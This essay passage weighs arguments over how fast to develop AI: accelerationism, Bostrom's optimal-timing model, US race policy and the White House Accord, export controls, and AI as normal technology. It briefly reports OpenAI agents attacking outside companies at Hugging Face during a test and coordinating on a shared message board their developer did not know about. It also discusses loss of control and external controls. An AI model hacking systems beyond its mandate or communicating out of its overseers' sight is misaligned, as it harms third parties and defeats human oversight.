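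The essay's case for markets is better, since it doesn't require the universe to have a purpose. It relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Regulation tends to make companies more alike, which leaves society with fewer experiments to learn from, and regulators know too little about a complicated economy to choose well themselves. But selection improves a population by eliminating its failures, which works only if the population survives them. Competitors can learn from a start-up's failure, but if an experiment with superintelligence ended in a permanent loss of control, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

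Many people who like markets would also dislike where e/acc's founders want growth to lead. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes no particular allegiance to biological life. Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who expect intelligence to need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. The founders do not worry that unconscious machines might replace people, because they expect conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones, but they give no evidence for this. The economist Philip Trammell, whom Mowshowitz quotes, fears that competition among self-replicating machines would leave the universe to whatever copies itself fastest.

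### Lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen is more concerned with human welfare. According to VentureBeat's summary, he argues that technology solves most of the world's problems when free markets drive it. He thinks the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion or more, as Rachyl Jones (2023) reported in Fortune. AI matters so much to him because it could speed up work on other problems, including disease. He therefore argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths it would otherwise have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

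Meyer (2023) argues that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is both political and utopian, though Andreessen denies it. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026, the firm reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss how technology could improve people's lives.

The charge of murder assumes that the delayed AI would have been safe. If it might kill people instead, anyone who released it too early could face the same charge. To decide which is worse, someone has to estimate the deaths from both delay and early release.

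The argument also assumes that developing AI faster would bring cures sooner. Nick Bostrom, who is sympathetic to faster development, doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If AI already proposes more drugs than hospitals can test, speeding up trials would save more lives than speeding up AI development.

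This argument also appeals to people outside the accelerationist camp. In 2024 Amodei described AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, and early in 2026 he ended another essay with "We have no time to lose". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) accused him of using that essay to argue for accelerationism. By September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

### The power to slow AI

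Slowing AI requires someone with the power to stop other people from building it. Some accelerationists think that power is more dangerous than the technology. Verdon and bayeslord argue that a central authority fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt, and that it receives poor information even when they are honest. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a pause that exempted national security could move AI work into the military, where the public would see less of it and a coup would be easier.

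Critics of the Pacing the Frontier letter made a similar case in 2026, appealing to liberal political theory. Samuel Hammond replied that liberalism itself began when people deferred to a common authority to stop killing each other. He pointed out that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely and then releasing the result. He also thought uncoordinated self-improvement could concentrate power in a few hands.

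Mowshowitz concedes that pacing AI means letting some group steer it, and that people are right to worry about this. But he asks what the letter's opponents expect to happen if one company gets many generations ahead and its AI outperforms people at everything. He suspects that most of them doubt this will happen. If progress stays gradual and several companies remain close together, competition can restrain each of them, and a powerful regulator looks like the larger threat. But if he is right, there may soon be no liberal order to protect.

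The liberty argument, like the objection that a halt would require too much surveillance, is stronger against a worldwide ban on research than against rules for a few companies with enormous data centres. Governments have restricted nuclear material for decades without becoming totalitarian, though far fewer businesses depend on it than on computing.

### Learning from use

Engineers rarely find every fault in a product before customers use it. OpenAI has therefore long released models in stages, which it calls iterative deployment, so that people can find problems while the models are still fairly weak. The accelerationists Verdon and bayeslord go further. They want society to keep its freedom to experiment, and they would let the market discover what a new technology is good for. Bostrom makes the related point that a pause would deprive the world of practice at living with weaker AI before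 stronger AI arrives.

Dean Ball, who signed the pacing letter, shares some of this confidence. He believes humanity has come through many transformations and that, with "even moderate prudence", AI will probably go extraordinarily well. Unlike the accelerationists, he wants a way to slow development in case people need time to adapt.

The argument is convincing for faults that someone can notice and repair, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. It supports releasing models more than training stronger ones, and a country could do the first without the second. It also depends on how fast new models come out. If capabilities jumped every day, as Hammond expects once AI does all the research, a dozen successors would be running before users had found the faults in one model.

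The attack on Hugging Face complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI learned about its agents' shared message board only because something went wrong, which fits the view that problems appear in use. But the agents were taking a test at the time, and the victims were outside companies that had not agreed to take part.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin wants to accelerate some technologies and keep the means to slow others. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but does not think the pursuit of profit reliably leads to the right technologies. He calls his position d/acc and first described it in a late-2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which he later discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Vitalik's new article* (2025), a translation of his follow-up essay "d/acc: one year later", explains that the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differentiated and defensive.

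One proposal is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters that stop infections, faster vaccines, and software that is harder to hack. If defence stays ahead of attack, a society can tolerate many people having powerful technology and has less need for an authority that decides who may use it. This answers part of the liberty argument, since an air filter protects people without anyone watching them.

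Defence is often hard to tell from attack. Buterin himself is wary of military technology, because a weapon built for one war may serve a very different purpose in the next. This applies even to weapons that may seem to favour the defender, such as those that Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used to cheaply destroy about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Defence also has to anticipate the attack. Filters and vaccines would help against an engineered virus whether a terrorist or an AI released it, but a superintelligence might find a method of attack that nobody had prepared for.

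Buterin therefore wants to keep the option of slowing AI development. He would first make the people who develop, deploy and use AI legally liable. If that proved too weak, he would add a "soft pause" built into industrial computing hardware, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's summary of the essay (2025). Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies. The permission would cover either all chips or none, so no government could stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

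How much time this would gain depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut after a little over two years and a 99% cut after about four and a half. That is longer than any delay Amodei has proposed. But governments would have to put the controls into the chips years before they needed them, and an accelerationist who fears central power would object to building such controls at all.

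### When a launch is worth the risk

Bostrom provides the calculation that Andreessen's argument lacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths.

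He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose that people have L₀ years left to live on average without it, and L₁ years if the launch goes well. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people an expected (1 − x) × L₁ years, so it beats never launching when

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the age of a typical person. For L₁, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives an average remaining life of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. In his results, a better life after the launch raises the acceptable risk further.

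| Years left after a good launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

So even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, someone who cared only about expected lifespan would accept a one-in-three chance of dying immediately. The control-first camp's limits on acceptable risk are far lower than any of these figures.

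The 97% acceptable risk depends heavily on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years to them, and the 40 years they have now are worth about 18. The acceptable risk then drops to 44%.

The formula also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. Killing 97% of people today so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think this gain justified the killing. Someone who accepts the gamble therefore needs a reason, such as fairness, to reject the killing.

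### The best date

The break-even compares launching now with never launching, but most opponents of speed want to launch later, once AI is safer. Bostrom's next model allows this. Each year of waiting, some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p₀, the best wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years.

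Suppose the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. Then p* is 18.6%, and the best wait is ln(0.20/0.186)/0.105, or about 8 months. In the first year, safety work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the delay would also lose about 2% of people. Waiting much longer would lose more lives than it saved.

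Bostrom's 97% figure is not much use as an argument for launching now, because it leaves out the option of launching later. If safety improves by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 19%. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3%.

The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean roughly 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, not at a steady rate from today. Putting the actual rate into the formula lowers the threshold for launching immediately from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the best wait in the example from eight months to about 11 years. The correction matters less for very long delays, because the people alive today would be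 older by then.

Other assumptions also move the date. Bostrom adds them one at a time, and these are some of his results for the best wait:

| Starting risk, and how much of it safety work removes each year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life afterwards twice as good | And extra years losing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
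| 50%, 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting makes people more patient because it shrinks the value of gaining centuries of life. The prospect of a better life afterwards makes them less patient. The last column reflects people's reluctance to bet the years they have on a much longer life. Bostrom says his results mostly favour modest delays, which is fair when safety work goes quickly. When it goes slowly, changing a single assumption can move the best delay from none to 29 years. Even under the cautious assumptions in the last column, people accept large risks, and in the second row they launch when the chance of extinction is still about 21%.

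A prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worst-off, would launch sooner still. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom considers the objection that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, which would be a reason to favour the young and wait longer. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Many old people value their lives highly even now. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

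A medical breakthrough that did not need AGI would strengthen the case for waiting. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face about the same risk of death as they would by waiting just under ten years today. Someone who wants a halt could therefore answer Andreessen by funding research on ageing and narrow medical AI.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI and then slow down. He expects safety research to make only moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers lack the system they most need to study. Once they have it, he assumes a burst of progress, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows. On these assumptions, a pause is most valuable during that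 burst.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe is 50%. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice would be to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. He would also base the launch date on test results, launching soon if a system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

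This advice assumes that the danger begins with the launch. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before anyone had decided to launch anything. If developers cannot contain an AGI while they study it, hurrying to build one brings the danger without guaranteeing the careful pause that was supposed to follow.

### Money and lifespans

Andreessen promises both wealth and longer lives, but wealth justifies much less risk than longer lives do. The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

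Suppose, for example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Another year of AI is then worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption, since 10% / 1% = 10. If they start out valuing it at six times their consumption, the risk is worth taking at first. But that multiple rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less.

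| How extra consumption affects welfare | When to stop | Total risk of extinction by then | Consumption by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | After 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 times today's |

People who accept the same facts about AI could therefore differ nearly tenfold in how long they would run it, depending only on how much they would enjoy being rich. If AI also lowers death rates, they should all tolerate much more risk. A family with two cars may have little use for a third but would still want another 20 years together, so the case for speed is much stronger when it rests on medicine than on wealth.

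### Future people

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. Häggström found this very uncharacteristic of a philosopher known for stressing the enormous number of people who may live in the distant future. If those people count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining lives of eight billion people, and the harm from a delay would be far smaller by comparison.

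Bostrom had made that case himself in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Humanity could eventually settle other galaxies, so each second of delay loses a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a decade's delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion. He also noted that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

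Under the timing formula, the best wait depends heavily on this choice. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the reason to hurry is the yearly chance that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, destroys civilisation first, rather than the deaths of individuals during the wait. If that chance is 0.1% (an invented figure), the starting risk from AGI is 20%, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

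Accelerationists can reply that the world is more dangerous than that and that advanced AI would help protect it. If the yearly chance of destruction were 1%, the best delay would fall to about eight years. They can also deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist. Bostrom observes that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. But most people would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive had a long and happy life, so they seem to care whether humanity continues.

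Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores what living people want. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would reject the whole idea and not accept even 1%. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Accelerationists could answer that nobody asks the dying whether they consent to a delay either. But most people could still choose superintelligence after a delay, while nobody could choose anything after extinction.

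When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out factors needed to choose the best date all things considered. Häggström calls such caveats a "deniability clause", and Bostrom does state the surgery comparison as a general conclusion without repeating the caveats.

The accelerationists' best reply to the argument from future people is that a delay might never end. Permanently failing to build superintelligence could waste the future almost as thoroughly as extinction. Bostrom compares the risk to that of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge of a launch may usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each generation would have its own reasons to wait. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who signed the pacing letter, considers a permanent delay unlikely. He thinks hardly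 anything would do more than postpone AI's benefits, and he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay unless a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. He therefore prefers a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most, and in his model the best pause is often longer than a year.

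## Speed as national strategy

Accelerationists want AI sooner because they expect it to do a great deal of good. But someone who wishes nobody had invented AI can still want their own country to build it quickly, if a rival is building it too and will not wait. Some of the physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb dreaded the weapon but were more afraid that Germany would get it first.

US officials base the argument for speed on three premises: leading in AI gives a country a decisive advantage, America's lead over China is small enough to lose, and China will not slow down just because the United States does.

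These premises show only that slowing down has a downside. Whether to slow down anyway depends on the risks of going fast. Suppose that slowing down would raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of a permanent loss of control by 5 points (both figures are invented). Going fast is then better only if a Chinese lead would be more than a quarter as bad as losing control. For someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy, as Trump seems to, any harm from a Chinese lead is enough to justify going fast.

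The first premise is easier to believe the more powerful AI becomes. If AI turns out like electricity, the leading country gets richer and the runner-up also does well. If AI soon takes over its own development, a lead of a few months might grow into military superiority that nobody can challenge. But a system that powerful would also be the hardest to control. Fearing a Chinese superintelligence while dismissing the fear of an uncontrolled one isn't quite a contradiction, since a machine could be brilliant at designing weapons without having aims of its own. Still, anyone who holds both views needs to explain why such a powerful AI would remain under human control.

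### The administration's case

At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States, with American chips. He told the Europeans that their privacy and content rules burdened American companies, and invited them to copy the American approach.

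Vance's speech contains the line most often quoted against the administration, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Spectator's *Read*). Much of the speech, though, is ordinary accelerationism. He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that restrictions would protect incumbents.

The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it said America must win as it won the space race. It wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money, and to speed up permits for data centres. It also told intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects and compare how quickly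 rivals adopt AI.

The Hill reported that outside observers at the time generally agreed that the race was real and important. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, accepted that being first has clear advantages but objected to the comparison with the space race, because AI is not winner-take-all. A Moon landing happens once, whereas a country that comes second in AI can still use the technology and may catch up. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

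The plan says that the bottleneck to realising AI's potential is slow adoption, especially by large organisations such as hospitals, and not necessarily the supply of models. This claim is another difficulty for opponents of pacing. If it is right, the United States could gain much of the promised wealth from the models it already has, and would give up less by slowing the training of new ones than talk of a race suggests. The military case for speed would be less affected, since an army might need only a few copies of the best model.

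The plan also has chapters on making AI easier to understand and control, and on evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Officials who want to win the race can therefore support safety research, though they object to making development wait for it.

Trump made this objection in September 2026, when he rejected Amodei's call for pacing and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

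David Sacks, who still advises Trump, instead backed the idea of a slowdown but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because a voluntary American delay would give China as much time to catch up as a compulsory one of the same length. His remark makes more sense as an objection to regulation.

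### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and in an executive order the same day he directed the government to do the same wherever the law allows. The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies are training now, not just systems that far exceed human abilities.

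The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, commits each company to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
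3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories allowed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves, but Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for now.

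The accord appeals to race advocates because it adds safeguards without limiting how fast companies can develop AI. A company could fulfil all four commitments while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. The accord contains no waiting period and no capability threshold at which work must stop. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed would report to the company's own board, and the government would have no new power to intervene.

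The accord has something in common with pacing. Amodei welcomed it because it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, though an auditor who visits occasionally sees less than one with an employee's access. If the auditors prove competent and independent, a later government could give them legal powers more easily than it could create a new profession.

### The Super Intelligence Force

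Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. The force includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

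Clayton had already told CNBC that no American should consider a pause a good strategy, since other countries would continue. On taking the job, he told The Wall Street Journal that coming second increases the risks from AI, particularly from adversaries, while being first "will better enable us to address those risks".

This position treats leadership in AI as a safety measure. Leadership works well against dangers from other countries, such as a Chinese cyberattack that better American models could detect. It works less well against a loss of control, because the leading country could be the first to build a system it cannot control. A lead reduces that risk mainly if the country uses it to slow down and study its models, but Clayton opposes a pause.

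The Democrats' victory in the midterms did not change the administration's direction. On 5 November, two days after the vote, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions and protect American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated aims do not include limiting how fast companies train new models.

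Members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company fails to keep a commitment, though embarrassment is the only penalty for doing so.

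One NDTV interviewee, the investor Ritesh Malik, expects no sweeping federal law before 2029 because the White House remains opposed to heavy regulation.

### Europe and Britain

European governments make a milder version of the argument. They worry less about an enemy with superior weapons than about losing investment, companies and talented people to countries with looser rules, including their ally the United States.

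In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties that its AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. Officials wanted to make European companies more competitive, and they also postponed the duties because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

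The postponement shows that governments far less hostile to regulation than Trump's will also delay rules when they fear falling behind. It is weak evidence of how fast Europe thinks anyone should build AGI, because the postponed rules cover systems such as recruitment software, and the Act regulates the most powerful general models separately.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place binding regulation on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill to align with the Trump administration, amid worries that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and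 a single regulator.

The third premise is easy to defend in Britain, since a British slowdown would hardly affect what American or Chinese companies do. But Britain has no national lead to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain could lose jobs and influence by regulating alone, but those losses would be much smaller than the ones American officials describe.

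### How large the lead is

Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones is roughly in line with outside measurements. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones at four to eight months. This is only indirect evidence about China, since many of the best open models are Chinese but the comparison isn't between countries.

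All of these figures are uncertain. Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Developers can also make a model look better on tests by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. A gap measured in months also leaves out how many chips each country has. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is more powerful.

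People who agree on the figures still draw opposite conclusions. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for the West to slow down and stay ahead. A race advocate can reply that if the United States leads by four months and pauses for seven, China ends up three months ahead.

A simple model estimates how far American developers could delay their own progress before losing their lead. If they lead Chinese developers by L months of progress at full speed, and work at a fraction s of full speed while the Chinese work at a larger fraction r, the lead lasts L / (r − s) months. In that time, the Americans delay their own progress by (1 − s) × L / (r − s) months. The table assumes that the Americans work at half speed.

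| American lead | If China works at full speed | If China works at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Lead lasts 8 months and buys 4 months of delay | Lead lasts 16 months and buys 8 |
| 7 months | Lead lasts 14 months and buys 7 | Lead lasts 28 months and buys 14 |
| 12 months | Lead lasts 24 months and buys 12 | Lead lasts 48 months and buys 24 |

If China works at full speed, the Americans can't delay by more than their initial lead without falling behind. A seven-month lead would let them stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before China caught up. That is mostly too little for the year or two that Amodei wants, but it is enough for some of his proposals. Lifland expects the legal waiting period to cause a two-month delay, which would use up only half of even a four-month lead.

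The model assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, as the third premise implies. This is probably only partly true, because Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on the outputs of American ones. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the lead would last longer than the table suggests. For the same reason, racing ahead may widen the lead less than its advocates hope. If China can steal a finished model, faster training gains the United States almost nothing, and better security would protect its lead more than speed would.

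Race advocates can fairly reply that if AI begins to speed up its own development, the first country to reach that point might gain a lead that others can't close. A two-month delay just before then could matter more than a year's delay in 2023. Pacing advocates most want to slow down at the same point, because people would have the least time to notice a mistake.

Keeping a lead can also become a reason to hurry, whatever the evidence shows about the rival. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

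### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Race advocates support these export controls because they could widen the American lead, and many pacing advocates support them because a wider lead leaves more time for caution. The Action Plan has chapters on enforcing the chip controls and closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while "holding the line" on the controls.

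Race advocates disagree about selling chips to China because they mean different things by leading. If leading means having the most capable models, selling chips gives away part of the lead. But sales may strengthen the lead if it means having the largest ecosystem, as the Action Plan puts it, because Chinese developers will keep building their software around American hardware. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, makes the second argument. He also advises Trump, and his company sells the chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

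Huang's argument has some force, since a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has a strong reason to help a domestic supplier improve. But the Chinese government wants its own chip industry anyway. Continued sales might slow that industry without stopping it, while letting Chinese developers train better models on American chips.

Chinese companies can also get around export controls by buying chips smuggled through third countries or by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Better enforcement would help with both.

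Improved algorithms are harder to keep from a rival. Suppose the controls leave Chinese developers with a quarter of the computing power that Americans have. At the eight-month halving rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, Chinese developers could match today's American models in 16 months without more chips. American models would also have improved by then, so China would still be behind, but the lag would not grow if the chip shortage stayed constant. To keep China working at three-quarters speed, as in the last column of the table, the controls would have to make the shortage worse every year.

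The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips. But American negotiators could also offer to relax some of the controls in exchange for a slowdown that inspectors can verify. A pacing advocate might gladly accept that trade, while someone who wants American dominance would probably want to keep the controls.

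## Positions that reject the choice between fast and slow

Accelerationists, race advocates and people who want a halt all believe that much depends on how fast companies develop AGI. Some of their critics think the important choices are instead about how people use AI, whom it already harms, or who owns it.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but they call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can shape and govern as they have governed other powerful tools, rather than as something like a new species.

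They think the argument over speed confuses several kinds of progress. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, uses software to illustrate four stages:

1. Methods: language models get better at writing code.
2. Products: companies build coding agents that programmers can use.
3. Early adoption: programmers learn by trial and error how to work with the agents.
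4. Adaptation: firms, jobs and laws change to suit the technology. Companies might write all their own software, for example, instead of buying it.

A laboratory can speed up the first stage, but Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software. Factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine but kept the belts and gears that had carried its power around the building, and this didn't work well. The large gains came when owners brought power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around an assembly line. They also had to hire and train workers differently.

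Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that people may ignore a capability they already have. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Their use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which shows that some barriers to adoption can be removed quickly. Rebuilding a hospital's routines or changing the law on medical liability would take much longer.

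Unreliability also holds back adoption. An agent that scores 70% on a test might handle 70 kinds of invoice perfectly and fail on 30 others, so a firm could use it for those 70 kinds. Or it might have a 30% chance of getting any invoice wrong, in which case someone has to check them all. Narayanan's team found that agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

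He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts it would lead straight to superintelligence. Clinical trials, for instance, may still take 10 to 15 years no matter how good the model is. He also expects automated research to improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, much more than creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

Like the White House's Action Plan, Narayanan treats adoption as the bottleneck. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. If he is right, a one-year halt on training would delay few of AI's economic benefits, so he and Kapoor need another reason to oppose a halt.

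### Control and resilience

One such reason is that they think achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", because the limits on an AI system can lie outside it, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank could require a person's signature for every payment above $10,000, and a cleverer payment program would still need the signature.

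They also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. No machine will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow too fast, and they think a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. In most other tasks, they argue, people's knowledge and tools hold them back rather than their brains, so better AI makes people more capable too. Narayanan wants people working with AI to stay ahead of AI working alone. He would consider it dystopian for AI systems to own and run companies, even if the systems were aligned. Aguirre fears much the same world, but Narayanan is more confident that politics can prevent it.

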